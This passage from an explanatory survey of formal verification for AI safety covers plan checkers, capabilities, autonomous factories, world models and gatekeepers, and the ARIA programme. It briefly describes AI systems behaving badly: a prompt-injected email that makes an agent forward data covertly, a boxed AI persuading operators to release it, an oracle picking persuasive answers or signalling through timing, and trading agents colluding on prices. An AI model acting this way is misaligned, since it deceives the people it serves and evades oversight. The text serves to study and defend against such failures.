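The definition of strength also does not rule out memorisation. If the distribution covers only a thousand questions, a program that stores the thousand answers has the highest possible strength but can do nothing new. If there are too many questions to memorise, nobody can test a program on all of them, so proving its strength requires a general argument for why its search method works. Programmers rarely have such arguments, even for much simpler search programs.

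A math oracle could be useful for safety research, for example by proving properties of another AI system's design. But a correct answer can still do harm, because the interface restricts what the oracle can output but not what people do with it. If someone asks for the factors of a large number that happens to be a bank's public key, the right answer helps them break into the bank. Another risk, noted in the proposal, is that people could ask for a program that pursues some goal as effectively as possible, and then run it.

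### Plans that a checker reads first

In *Guardians of the Agents* (2025), the computer scientist Erik Meijer proposes an interface for AI agents that use tools. Such agents usually call one tool at a time and read the result before choosing the next step. This exposes them to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the data the agent reads. In Meijer's example, a user asks for a summary of her email, and one message contains an instruction to send the summary to an outside address without telling her.

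Meijer's agent writes a complete plan in a restricted format before it sees any email, such as fetching the messages, summarising them and returning the summary. A checker compares the plan with a security policy, and an ordinary program runs the plan only if it passes. One such policy forbids any plan that could put fetched email into the body of a message to an address outside the company. The malicious email can't add a step because the plan is complete before the email is fetched. If the attacker hides the instruction in the description of a tool instead, the agent may include the extra step in its plan, but the checker rejects the plan.

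Checking an agent's plan before it runs is close to proof-carrying code, but a plan is much shorter than a program and easier to check. It also has an advantage over guardrails, which monitor an agent while it works and may intervene only after it has read or sent something. Meijer also considers asking the user to approve each tool call, but expects that people would soon click "Allow" without reading.

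The agent loses some flexibility in return. A request such as "deal with whatever is urgent" depends on the contents of emails that the agent hasn't seen when it writes the plan. Meijer expects planning in code to make agents more reliable, but acknowledges that he hasn't formally measured its effect on their usefulness. The summarising step also still gives hostile text to a language model, and Meijer relies on conventional guardrails for that step. An attacker could no longer have the emails sent elsewhere but might still distort the summary.

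A plan can also be formally correct and still do damage. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete foo.txt and bar.txt, and the agent plans a single command that deletes every file ending in .txt. This plan satisfies a specification that only requires foo.txt and bar.txt to be gone afterwards. Meijer's remedy is a frame condition, which specifies what must stay the same. He adds one to the deletion tool's description, requiring that files that don't match the pattern remain.

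That is not enough to reject the plan, because deleting every text file still removes foo.txt and bar.txt. The user's request needs its own frame condition:

for every file *f* other than foo.txt and bar.txt, *f* exists afterwards if and only if it existed before.

With this condition, the checker rejects the command that deletes all text files. It still needs the tool's frame condition before it can accept the plan that deletes the two files one by one. If an expert's example about two files has this gap, people will probably leave much bigger gaps in requests that involve a whole business.

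### Permissions that a program can't forge

A capability is an unforgeable permission that names an object, such as a file or a network connection, and the operations its holder may perform on it. An operating-system kernel such as seL4 keeps capabilities in its own memory and lets programs refer to them only by number, so a program can't obtain one by guessing. A program can gain a new capability only by creating the object itself or by receiving the capability from a program it can already communicate with.

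People can therefore work out the limits on a component without looking at its code. Suppose an AI component can read one folder and send messages to a printing service, which can use only the printer. However the component rewrites itself, it can't reach the network, either directly or through the printing service. This guarantee disappears if someone later gives the printing service a network connection to download updates, even though the AI component's own permissions haven't changed. So a gate that relies on capabilities has to check the permissions of everything the component can reach.

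The proof of the xv6 kernel includes a guarantee of this type. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's theorem implies that an unverified program running in a sandbox can't modify any file unless it inherited a file descriptor, which is a numbered permission to use an open file. But the theorem allows the program to print anything on the console until the machine restarts, so it doesn't protect the person reading the screen.

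### An autonomous factory

Chlipala proposes a much wider interface in *Abstraction Boundaries and Bubbles of Legibility*. He wants people to create legible regions, parts of the world or the economy that they redesign so that automated reasoning can model them exactly. His recipe has three steps:

1. Find a part of the economy where machines can make all the decisions, with as little role as possible for minds that evolved.
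2. Design that region together with the AI agents that will occupy it, so that they can understand it as cheaply as possible.
3. Carefully define an interface with the rest of the world, which is the region's promise about the service it provides.

His main example is a factory inside a walled block of space. People bring requests to the interface and collect goods there. The formal specification describes the goods and rules out harms, such as toxic emissions that seep through the walls. It doesn't describe how the factory divides up the work.

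Since nobody works inside, the machines don't have to understand natural language or avoid injuring people on an assembly line. They may not need cameras, because they can move along fixed paths with easily detected markers. The software can be in languages no person understands, and it can rewrite itself, as long as proofs show that each version still meets the specification.

Several factories could join to form a larger one. If one makes batteries and another makes drills that use them, the outer promise covers only the finished drills, not internal details such as the batteries' exact voltage. Chlipala suggests the larger factory could invent new components, build new factories to make them, and still keep its outer promise. He expects the basic safety rules to be largely the same for each factory.

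Some safety rules don't extend so easily to many factories. Suppose each factory may release 1 kilogram of a pollutant into a river every day, and the river can absorb 50 kilograms a day. A hundred factories will poison the river even if each one follows its own rule. The outer interface has to limit the total amount released, and probably the use of land and energy too.

Nobody has built such a factory. Chlipala's case that it could work and stay safe can be put as five claims:

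1. Good abstractions make messy physics reliable enough to reason about.
2. Proving a layered system correct as a whole leaves only its top and bottom specifications to get right.
3. People can build regions where AI deals only with AI, and automated reasoning can model them exactly.
4. It is easier to specify what a program needs than what a person wants.
5. A region can therefore improve itself freely inside while its outer promise stays fixed.

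### How digital logic hides physics

The voltage in a wire can take any value within a range. Engineers design digital circuits to keep voltages near the two ends of this range, and they treat any voltage above a threshold in the middle as 1 and any voltage below it as 0. Suppose the ends are 0 and 1 volt, the threshold is 0.5 volts, and every gate (a basic circuit such as AND) outputs a voltage within 0.1 volts of one end. Interference of less than 0.4 volts then has no effect, and the next gate restores the signal, so errors don't build up over millions of gates. If each stage of an analogue circuit added an error of 0.1%, the result could be off by a factor of 2.7 after a thousand stages.

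Designers can therefore build adders from gates, and processors from adders, while thinking only about 0s and 1s. Chlipala has never taken a class in electrical engineering, but he has developed working hardware.

Chlipala acknowledges that the abstraction sometimes fails. A cosmic ray can disturb a circuit, and a saboteur could flip important bits by heating the processor with a hair dryer. He argues that engineers have made such failures rare enough to ignore most of the time. But a self-improving system isn't limited to the ordinary use in which these failures are rare. Its search for efficient designs can exploit mistakes in the model as well as gaps in a specification.

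It is also unclear how far the comparison with chips extends to a factory. A chip's logic gates correct small errors automatically, but robot arms drift and dust collects on sensors. Engineers can add corrections, such as pins that force a part into the right position, but they need a different one for each kind of error.

### Proving all the layers together

A program depends on a compiler, which depends on a processor. Each layer needs a specification of the one below, and these inner specifications can be much longer than the specification of the program itself. In *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope*, Chlipala argues that people don't have to trust the inner specifications if they prove the layers together.

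Let S be the promise that a program P should keep. Let L be the definition of the programming language and M the definition of the processor's instructions. A history is a record of all inputs and outputs. The proof combines three theorems:

- Program: every history that L allows for P satisfies S.
- Compiler: every history that M allows for the compiled code is one that L allows for P.
- Processor: every history that the circuit can produce when it runs the compiled code is one that M allows.

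Every history the circuit can produce therefore satisfies S. The definitions L and M don't appear in this conclusion, so nobody has to read them. People still have to get S and the description of the circuit's behaviour right.

Suppose M wrongly defines the multiply instruction as adding two numbers. If the processor multiplies, the processor's proof fails. If the processor adds, its proof succeeds, but the compiler's proof fails when the compiler uses that instruction to multiply. If the processor adds and the compiler never uses the instruction, all the proofs succeed and the mistake does no harm.

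Separate proofs can miss disagreements about an interface. Chlipala gives the example of a program that reads the 101st element of a list of 100. The programmer may have assumed that this returns a harmless default value. The compiler may treat it as an error that can't happen, and so remove safety checks from later code. The program and the compiler could both have valid proofs, based on different definitions of the language. In *Foundational Integration Verification of Diverse Software and Hardware Components*, Erbsen (2023) therefore recommends verifying both the code that provides each interface and the code that uses it, then combining the proofs.

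#### A light bulb and a garage door

In *The Verified IoT Lightbulb* (2020), Chlipala, Erbsen and colleagues tested this approach on a controller that switches a light bulb on and off in response to network commands. They first built it with a commercial processor and the ordinary GCC compiler. They then replaced the hardware and the software separately with versions defined in Coq, and showed that each new version worked with the conventional version of the other.

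In *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System*, Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues (2021) present a single machine-checked proof that covers the application, the device drivers, the compiler and a processor that uses RISC-V, an open instruction set. They describe it as the first such proof for a realistic embedded system.

Bourgeat, Clester and colleagues (2021) confirm in *Flexible Instruction-Set Semantics via Type Classes* that the final theorem doesn't mention the RISC-V specification. The version used for the compiler differed from the official standard. It left out virtual memory and treated every exception (an interruption caused by an error) as a complete failure, because the compiler's code never relies on either. This was harmless, since the proofs of the compiler and the processor used the same simplified version.

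In *Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server*, Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues (2024) later verified a server that opens and closes a toy garage door when it receives a message from the holder of a secret key. Their proof, which uses several languages and verification tools, covers all of the server's software but not its processor. The definition of the machine's instructions is therefore the bottom specification, and people have to trust it again. Such definitions can be wrong. The xv6 proof also stops at the machine's instructions, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the official RISC-V model it depends on.

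#### What can still go wrong

Proving the layers together catches only mistakes that affect S. If S doesn't mention timing, any layer can still leak secrets through it, as Spectre and Meltdown did. Chlipala (2018), in *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs*, therefore recommends including the time of every observable action in the definition of what programs do. Researchers have since proved that small security devices don't leak, using proofs that connect five levels from the specification to the circuit. Such proofs need a longer top-level specification because people have to state what an observer may learn.

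The light-bulb controller supports Chlipala's claim about layers well, but it is a tiny system with an unusually simple purpose, and people wrote exact definitions for all its parts. If one layer were a trained model, the proof would need a precise statement of what that model guarantees to the layer above, and usually nobody has one.

### Building places for AI alone

Chlipala thinks that many problems in AI come from giving AI systems jobs designed for people. It may be easier to change the surroundings than to build an AI system that copes with them. People are especially hard to model, because human brains did not evolve to be easy for an algorithm to understand. Chlipala would extend the factory's design to whole economic zones where only AI is allowed. Agents there would compete under fixed rules about who controls which computers, much as companies compete under property law.

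AI that worked only in zones without people could do just some of what people want from it. It could make medicines in a factory, but it couldn't teach a child or advise a patient.

Legible regions would also have to compete with unrestricted AI systems, which can take over an existing job without anyone rebuilding the workplace. Chlipala expects "enormous" cost reductions from an automated factory but gives no estimate. The semiconductor industry shows that an expensive abstraction can pay for itself many times over. But Galois points out that almost none of the compilers, microkernels and similar components in use today are formally verified, although these are the easiest programs to specify. AI systems have since made proofs much cheaper, but not the rebuilding of a factory.

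Agents might also attack each other's regions. Chlipala accepts that it seems impossible to prevent all sabotage, and compares this to wars that interrupt trade without making trade pointless. An attack could break the abstractions and force agents to deal directly with the laws of physics, in which case he expects less understandable methods such as deep learning to dominate. The guarantees would then fail just when someone was trying to cause harm. A region could shut down whenever its sensors detect conditions outside its model, but attackers could then stop production whenever they liked.

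### Programs as customers

In *Why Software Requirements Get Easier in an AI Economy*, Chlipala argues that programs make better customers than people do. A program must have an unambiguous meaning for a computer to run it, and people have also had to understand programs well enough to maintain them. Human customers often can't describe what they need until they have tried a draft, and they sometimes benefit when others don't know exactly what they want. If everyone knew exactly what impressed an employer, for example, impressing the employer would prove little. Some requirements are already written down, such as the Internet standards that explain in great detail how a web browser should render a page from its code.

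This argument is convincing for well-specified programs, but a program's code determines only what it does, which may differ from what anyone wanted. Every PDF reader's code has an unambiguous meaning when a computer runs it, yet Galois still couldn't establish what PDF readers should do.

Chlipala also concedes that learned components are hard to understand in this way, because their weights have little visible structure. He takes this as a reason to prefer other methods, and warns that there may be only a short time to choose between inscrutable learned systems and systems with proofs. But the AI agents that could run a legible region today are learned models, so his argument applies much better to the programs they write than to the agents themselves. A region that used these agents would need checks on their actions inside it, perhaps like those Meijer proposes for plans.

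### A fixed promise and a changing interior

If the other claims hold, the outer promise can serve as the property S in the induction over versions, even if the compiler, processor and programming language all change.

Bourgeat and colleagues give a small example of such a change. Some cheap processors have no multiply instruction, so a program called a trap handler takes over whenever other software tries to multiply. The researchers proved that a correctly configured machine with this handler reaches the same results as a machine that multiplies in hardware. Programmers can therefore ignore the difference except when speed matters, because the theorem doesn't limit how much longer the software version takes.

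The system can't improve in ways that its specification doesn't allow. A factory specified to make drills may become extremely good at making them, but people have to write a new specification before it can make a new medicine.

When several regions interact, their guarantees must also work together. Suppose two factories share a power line, and each guarantees that its voltage will stay within limits as long as the other's does. Both could then exceed the limits at the same moment without either violating its guarantee. A common remedy is to make each guarantee last one step longer than its assumption, so that if one factory's voltage has stayed within limits up to step *n*, the other's must stay within limits up to step *n* + 1. If both start within limits, then by induction both always stay within them.

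This doesn't prevent harmful cooperation that the promises don't cover. Two trading agents could learn to keep prices high by watching each other's offers, even if every offer is permitted and they never exchange a forbidden message. Preventing this takes a rule about the agents' combined behaviour, which someone has to think of in advance.

### How this differs from an AI in a box

An older idea in AI safety is to keep a powerful AI system in a "box", cut off from the world except for something like a text connection to its operators. Critics have argued that such a system could still persuade someone to let it out. Chlipala describes his proposal as a kind of mirror image of this idea, because its boundary protects AI systems from the complexity of the human world. In simpler surroundings, they can use reasoning that a proof checker can verify instead of the opaque rules learned from data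 that they would otherwise need.

A box is supposed to work even if nobody knows anything about the system inside it. A legible region depends on a proof about what happens inside, and its walls keep the surroundings simple enough to make that proof possible. Without the proof, an autonomous factory would be more dangerous than a traditional box, because it can make physical objects while a boxed system can only send text.

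A formal interface can nevertheless reduce the danger of persuasion. A factory that accepts orders in a formal language and delivers only the specified goods has little opportunity to persuade anyone. The math oracle outputs text, but a proof checker can verify its proofs, so people don't have to read them. People would still read some of its answers, and if a question has many correct answers, the oracle could choose the one most likely to influence them.

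## Interfaces with the physical world and with people

The specification of a sorting routine covers only its input and output lists, but the specification of an autonomous factory also has to cover its effects on the surroundings, such as whether the air nearby is safe to breathe. Proving that the factory meets this specification requires a world model, a mathematical description of the surroundings that predicts the effects of the system's outputs. A proof checker can't verify that the world model is right, because it has no access to the world.

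### World models, specifications and verifiers

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general scheme with three parts. The world model describes how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, for example that the chance of a fatal accident stays below one in a million per year. The verifier shows that the system meets the specification in the world model, either with a proof or with a reliable limit on the probability of failure.

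A "gatekeeper" blocks any proposed action that the verifier doesn't approve. As with a fixed filter on a model's outputs, this doesn't require anyone to understand the AI system itself.

Each part can be strong or weak, and Dalrymple and colleagues grade them on numbered scales. The table gives some of the grades.

| Part | Weak | Intermediate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect (1) | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited (3) | Models with a proof that they simplify the laws of physics correctly (4) |
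| Safety specification (0–7) | Plain-language rules that an AI system interprets (2) | Hand-written formal rules for a few properties (3) | A complete encoding of everything people might want (7) |
| Verifier (0–10) | Improvised tests (1) | An automated search that would cover every input if it ran forever (6) | A proven upper limit on the probability of failure (9) |

A strong verifier can't make up for a weak world model, because a proof holds only within the world model it uses. The highest grade goes to systems that use no world model, because their specification has to hold in every possible world. In practice, this works only for guarantees about the outputs themselves, such as the theorem about sorting.

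A guarantee can allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a system proved safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a controller that acts once a second, with ε at one in a million, the guaranteed probability of safety is about 92% over a day and almost zero over a year. The system may well stay safe for longer, but the proof is no longer a reason to expect it. Someone also has to estimate ε, and the estimate has to hold for whatever the system does, including actions nobody has tried.

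### A factory that must not release poison

Suppose a factory has to guarantee that no toxic emission leaves the building. Taken literally, this is impossible, because ordinary air contains traces of carbon monoxide, and air that enters the building will leave it again. The specification therefore needs a list K of toxic substances and a limit Lₖ for each one. Let Eₖ(*t*) be the amount of substance *k* that leaves per second at time *t*, not counting what came in from outside. The requirement is

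for every *k* in K and every time *t*, Eₖ(*t*) ≤ Lₖ.

Eₖ has to include every route out of the factory, such as waste water and the finished goods. Otherwise the factory could meet its limits by pouring poisons down the drain.

Take one gas with a limit of 10 milligrams per second. All the air leaves through a chimney, at no more than 2 cubic metres per second, so the factory meets the limit if the air never contains more than 5 milligrams of the gas per cubic metre. A controller closes a valve in the chimney when a sensor reading reaches a threshold θ. In the same units, the sensor is wrong by at most 0.5, and the concentration rises by at most 0.2 per second. The valve takes at most 10 seconds to shut. Until then, the concentration can't exceed

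θ + 0.5 + 0.2 × 10 = θ + 2.5.

A threshold of 2.5 therefore keeps the concentration at or below 5. A proof checker could confirm this argument and the controller's code, but not the physical assumptions behind them.

| Assumption | How it could be false |
|---|---|
| All the air leaves through the chimney | A seal cracks, or a robot leaves a loading door open |
| The sensor is never wrong by more than 0.5 | It ages, another gas confuses it, or someone tampers with it |
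| The concentration rises by at most 0.2 per second | A tank bursts |
| The valve shuts within 10 seconds | Corrosion slows it down |
| K includes every toxic substance the factory could release | A new process makes an unlisted compound, or doctors discover that a supposedly harmless one causes cancer |
| Nothing toxic forms outside the building | Sunlight turns nitrogen oxides and solvent vapours into ozone |

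The proof would still be valid if corrosion slowed the valve to 30 seconds, but the concentration could reach 9 and the emission 18 milligrams per second, almost twice the limit.

Engineers can make some of these assumptions safer, for example by adding a second sensor. If each sensor fails in one case in 1,000, and the failures are independent, both will fail in one case in a million. But if a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, such as dust, both will fail in about one case in 10,000.

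The list of toxic substances is harder to get right because it depends on human bodies as well as on the factory. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic. That also depends on facts about human cells, which people have to learn by observation.

### Hardware that enforces the rules

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes building safety requirements into machines. It defines provably compliant hardware as a physical device that provably meets a formal specification, such as a lock that opens only with the correct key. A provable contract is a rule that secure hardware checks before it allows a physical action. For example, an AI chip could block programs that lack a safety proof, and a DNA synthesiser could block dangerous sequences. Other contracts could stop an AI system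 from running after a certain date, outside a certain area, or once a regulator stops sending it digital tokens.

Provable meta-contracts control changes to other contracts, for instance by requiring a vote. For a self-improving system, a meta-contract could determine who may change the specification S.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that only proof is enough against a powerful adversary. They reason from Gödel's completeness theorem that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a sufficiently capable AI system may find. This is right in principle for a fully described machine with finitely many states, though the proof may be far too long to find. The argument is weaker for a device in the physical world, because the absence of a proof shows only that the property fails in some world that fits the axioms, which may not be the actual world.

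Having a valid proof about an unsafe device is more dangerous than having no proof. Tegmark and Omohundro mention an attack in which someone hides a capacitor in a chip, and a rarely used instruction charges it until it opens a back door. A model of the chip as logic gates doesn't include the capacitor, so a proof of security in that model would not rule out the attack.

A device can carry sensors that detect tampering and then erase its secret keys. This prevents an attacker from taking control of the device, but the attacker could still disable it by triggering the sensors. Tegmark and Omohundro list provable tamper detection as an unsolved problem.

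A specification that is easy to write can also fail to ensure the security it is meant to provide. Tegmark and Omohundro write that it is quite easy to specify that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. They also report that for 15 years, the code that prevented an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was 00000000. A lock with that code could satisfy the specification even though the code is easy to guess.

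### Meaning, consent and persuasion

Emissions, voltages, speeds and doses are measurable, so people can set limits on them and instruments can check those limits. Many other harms depend on what something means to a person. Andrew Dickson, a critic of these proposals, points out in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a genuine photograph can be very misleading out of context. The image alone doesn't show whether its use is honest or misleading.

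Consent has a similar problem. Software can check that a patient signed a form, but not that the patient understood it. A signature may be good evidence of understanding in an ordinary clinic, but it becomes poor evidence if a system learns to collect as many signatures as possible.

People can still write explicit rules for some questions of permission. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, give the example of an agent that rebooks business trips. It may act alone only if the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same and the new fare is at most $200 higher; otherwise it has to ask. These conditions are easy to check, but meeting them shows only that the agent had permission. Armesto and Kolb note that the rules may be unjust or incomplete. A series of permitted steps can also be wrong as a whole, as when the same person drafts a payment and approves it.

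Persuasion is harder still. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a world model should allow for a set of possible human behaviours rather than predict exactly what people will do, and that the proof should cover every behaviour in that set. This can work for a self-driving car. Pedestrians may step into the road at any moment, but they can't run at 100 kilometres per hour, so the car can choose a speed that is safe whatever they do.

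This method fails for a system that talks to people. If the model allows a listener to react to a message in any way, every message could lead to disaster, and the gatekeeper has to block them all. The gatekeeper can approve a message only if the model rules out the reactions that would lead to disaster, which requires a reliable theory of how people can react to what they are told.

Another approach is to give the system too little choice to influence anyone. If a question has many correct answers, the math oracle could choose the most persuasive one. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Nora Ammann, 2025) proposes requiring a proof that the correct answer is unique. The system can then only give that answer or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit of information.

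Commenters on the essay noticed that a system could still send signals by varying how long it takes to answer. One asked how much economically valuable work would fit the restriction. Probably little would, because even a request for a drill design has a huge number of acceptable answers.

### The case against guarantees about the world

Dickson mainly objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. This gave them a guarantee about bugs in the program, but not about the landing or even the computer's transistors. Roughly half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20% of the risk. Perfect software would therefore lower the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

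Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that the only way to predict precisely how a new virus will affect someone is to simulate the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022, leading researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

Even a perfect model would need data about the starting conditions. Google researchers took years to map about a millionth of a human brain, and the map takes up 1.4 petabytes. Developers trying to prove that a chatbot won't spread misinformation wouldn't even know whose brain to model, because its answer could end up in a private email or a political speech.

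Dickson also doubts that AI will help in time. AI may get good at writing proofs, but the main difficulties are in modelling and specification, where Dickson expects major help only from superintelligent AI, if at all. Finally, someone who receives a proof about a machine still has to check that it describes the actual machine they have, which may require taking the machine apart.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model only moves the problem, because someone then has to show that the model matches reality. Parts of reality are also unknown. For example, scientists recently found RNA in the human gut that assembles itself into rectangles, and they have little idea what it does. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people ask directly what could go wrong and why they think it won't.

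### How well the replies work

Ammann's main reply is that a model can be incomplete and still be sound. For example, a model can correctly put a temperature below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. This largely answers the objection about starting conditions. The chimney proof, for instance, needed only a limit on how fast the concentration could rise, not the position of every molecule.

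Conservative limits can also make biological safety checks simpler. Ammann suggests modelling how each of a virus's proteins interacts with each protein on the surface of a human cell, to check whether any could help the virus enter. If none could, the virus can't infect people, and this can be established without simulating a human body. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies. Like any conservative limit, it gives no protection against effects its model leaves out. It covers only harm from viruses that enter human cells, so it would miss a sequence that codes for a toxin or a crop disease.

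In a comment on Ammann's essay, Omohundro suggests that a DNA synthesiser could make only the sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. The machine's specification would then be simple and need no model of biology, which answers Dickson's objection about simulating bodies. The board would still have the difficult task of judging which sequences are safe, and the machine couldn't make a new medicine until the board approved it. Someone might also order two approved fragments and join them into something dangerous.

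Dickson wrote that advocates hope to guarantee failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe replied that the scheme requires only a quantified limit on the risk. This corrects Dickson's description, but the limit still needs a justification. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark argues that it should be illegal to sell artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human-level ability at any task) without quantitative safety limits, as it is for drugs. But the limits for drugs come from clinical trials, not from proofs about a model of the body, so the comparison supports better testing at least as much as proof.

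Ammann answers the objections about people mainly by narrowing the scheme's scope. Ammann concedes that it is unpromising for chatbots and poorly suited to problems that depend on what particular individuals do, and recommends it for fields that scientists understand well, such as power grids and supply chains. One commenter complained that advocates use narrow, well-understood fields to argue that guarantees are feasible, but cite the urgent need for guarantees on current or near-future AI to argue that they are important. That complaint seems fair, because a safe power grid, though valuable, doesn't show that a general-purpose AI system is safe.

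A monitor can compare observations with the world model while the system runs, and hand control to a simpler backup if they don't match. A guarantee that depends on assumptions becomes more useful when something checks them, so the same commenter, who liked this idea, was too harsh in thinking it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. In the factory, a pressure gauge could reveal an open loading door but not an unlisted poison.

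Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI systems to help build the models, for example by drafting them and looking for counterexamples, while people audit the results. Ammann expects the same. If Dickson's claim was about software, it was too pessimistic, since AI now writes large proofs and helps with specifications. There is much less evidence that AI can help build models of the physical world. It can collect what scientists have published about a compound, but that won't include toxic effects nobody has measured.

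Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI systems can plan well enough to be a serious danger, it must be possible to build accurate world models. This doesn't quite follow, because a safety proof has to cover everything the system might do, while a dangerous plan has to work only once.

Ammann suggests using cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware to show that a proof belongs to a particular machine. This would reduce the need for inspections, but people would have to trust the hardware.

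### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started a £59 million programme, *Safeguarded AI*, in 2024 under Dalrymple to test these ideas in practice. The original plan was to build a platform for world models and proofs, develop AI that could use it, and apply both to real systems such as power grids. ARIA hoped the results would persuade others to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

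In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* announced that the programme would no longer develop its own specialised AI. Dalrymple explained that ordinary frontier models would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for that work to the platform. It later cancelled a planned second round of physical applications and made cybersecurity the programme's main focus. Dalrymple's preferred demonstration was a verified firewall to protect internet connections between parts of critical infrastructure.

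Ammann has since become director. In the programme's May 2026 plan, also called *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, with open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents produce verified software and other systems.

In mid-2026, ARIA was still building and testing the tools. The team on one of its physical projects, on pharmaceutical supply chains, had interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of the processes, and was still working with companies to turn the models into products. By May, ARIA had committed all the money for tools but not all the money for applications. In August it was accepting proposals in quarterly batches and expected to fund only a few. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

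ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, not to problems with world models. Even so, the programme's main focus has moved from systems like power grids to ones like firewalls, which handle data and are much easier to model. Ammann still hopes to return to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. Engineers already use formal models for some aircraft controllers, but the programme hasn't yet shown that AI can extend such guarantees to much more complex physical systems.

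### When a successor outgrows the world model

Self-improvement makes an incomplete world model more dangerous. Let W(*p*) be the set of histories that the world model allows when version *p* is running, and R(*p*) the set that could really happen. A proof that every history in W(*p*) satisfies S shows that the real system is safe only if W(*p*) includes everything in R(*p*).

A sound gate ensures that W(pₙ) satisfies S for every version. But it can't ensure that W(pₙ) includes R(pₙ), because that is a fact about the world. People may have tested the world model carefully with p₀, but p₅₀ might do things that p₀ never did.

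Suppose the factory's world model includes the axiom that the gas concentration rises by at most 0.2 per second, which was true of the original chemical process. A successor then finds a hotter, faster process in which the concentration can rise by 1 per second. The controller hasn't changed, and the proof still passes the checker, so the gate accepts the new version. But the concentration can now reach 2.5 + 0.5 + 10 = 13, which means an emission of 26 milligrams per second, more than two and a half times the limit. An ordinary search for higher output could select such a process.

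A better specification would require each version to establish its own maximum rate. This solves the problem for quantities people have thought of, but not for a by-product missing from K or a physical effect missing from the model. The missing effect may be one that scientists already know about. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of their hardware.

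Ammann limits the scheme to AI systems that can't discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. A self-improving system could gain that ability from one version to the next, and a proof based on the old world model wouldn't reveal the change.

One remedy is for S to also require the system to stay within conditions where people have tested the model. Dalrymple and colleagues propose this for models based on the laws of physics. In the factory, it could mean using only approved processes within a fixed temperature range. The hotter process would then have to wait for new tests, even if it were harmless.

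Another remedy is to approve each version for a limited time and compare the model with new measurements before renewing the approval. This gives people a chance to find mistakes, but physical tests can't keep up with AI-written proofs. A standard cancer study in rats, for example, takes about two years.

The system itself might also propose a better world model. A gate can check that the new model is consistent with recorded measurements, but it can't prove that the model includes every effect that matters. A meta-contract could specify who has to approve the new model, but those people would still need evidence from outside the proof.

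## Guarantees for learned components that are updated

The factory's safety controller followed a short written rule, but the most capable AI systems of 2026 depend mainly on trained weights, which change with every round of training. Researchers have tried to get guarantees for such systems by checking the network's outputs, verifying the network itself, using an explanation of how the network works, and limiting how far an update can move the weights.

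### Checking a learner's actions against several models

A filter on a network's outputs, like SEVerA's, stays valid whatever happens to the weights. But a filter for a machine that moves needs a world model to determine which actions are safe, and that model may be wrong. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, avoid relying on a single model. Their system starts with a finite set of candidates. Each candidate has equations for how the surroundings behave, a rule for which actions are allowed, and a proof that the rule keeps the system safe if the equations are right. At every step, the system does three things:

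1. It removes any candidate that conflicts with the latest observations.
2. It works out which actions are safe under all the remaining candidates.
3. It lets the learning algorithm choose one of those actions.

If one of the original candidate models is accurate, the system never enters an unsafe state. The proof is by induction. Observations never conflict with the accurate model, so the system never removes it, and every action the system takes is therefore safe under that model. The learned part can change at every step without a new proof.

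Removing wrong candidates also leaves fewer rules restricting the learner. One version of the algorithm therefore favours safe actions whose results would rule out some candidates.

Fulton and Platzer also show how to produce new candidates from old ones. Their updates change the equations, the controller and the proof script together. One update turns a stationary obstacle into one that moves in a circle, makes the controller keep clear of the whole circle, and adapts the proof to match.

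In a simulated cruise control test where an unknown factor multiplied the car's acceleration, the method had no crashes in 1,000 training episodes, while an earlier method had 204.

#### When the true model is missing

Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second. One of its two candidate models assumes that it can brake at 8 metres per second squared, and the other assumes 5. Its stopping distance is 25 metres under the first model and 40 under the second, so the filter makes it brake at least 40 metres before an obstacle. On ice, the car can brake at only 2 metres per second squared and needs 100 metres. The car can detect that both models are wrong only after it starts to brake, when it is too late to stop before the obstacle.

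If implemented literally, the published algorithm also allows any action once no candidates remain, because it requires only that an action be safe under every remaining candidate. A real system should treat an empty candidate set as an alarm and switch to a cautious backup, but proving that the backup is safe would also require a model.

The theorem also assumes that the accurate model stays accurate. A car that has ruled out icy roads in a valley would have to restore that candidate model before driving up a mountain. In a simulation by Fulton and Platzer, a car similarly restores all its candidate models after driving through an intersection and before passing a pedestrian crossing.

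### Verifying the network itself

Some tasks require a guarantee about the network's output itself, for instance that slight camera noise won't make it misclassify a stop sign. Verifiers usually try to prove local robustness, which means that changing each pixel of a particular image by at most some small amount ε can't change the label.

Many verifiers check this property by calculating ranges. They start with the range of each pixel, work out the possible range of every value in the next layer, and continue layer by layer to the final scores. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is higher than the highest possible score for any other label, the property holds.

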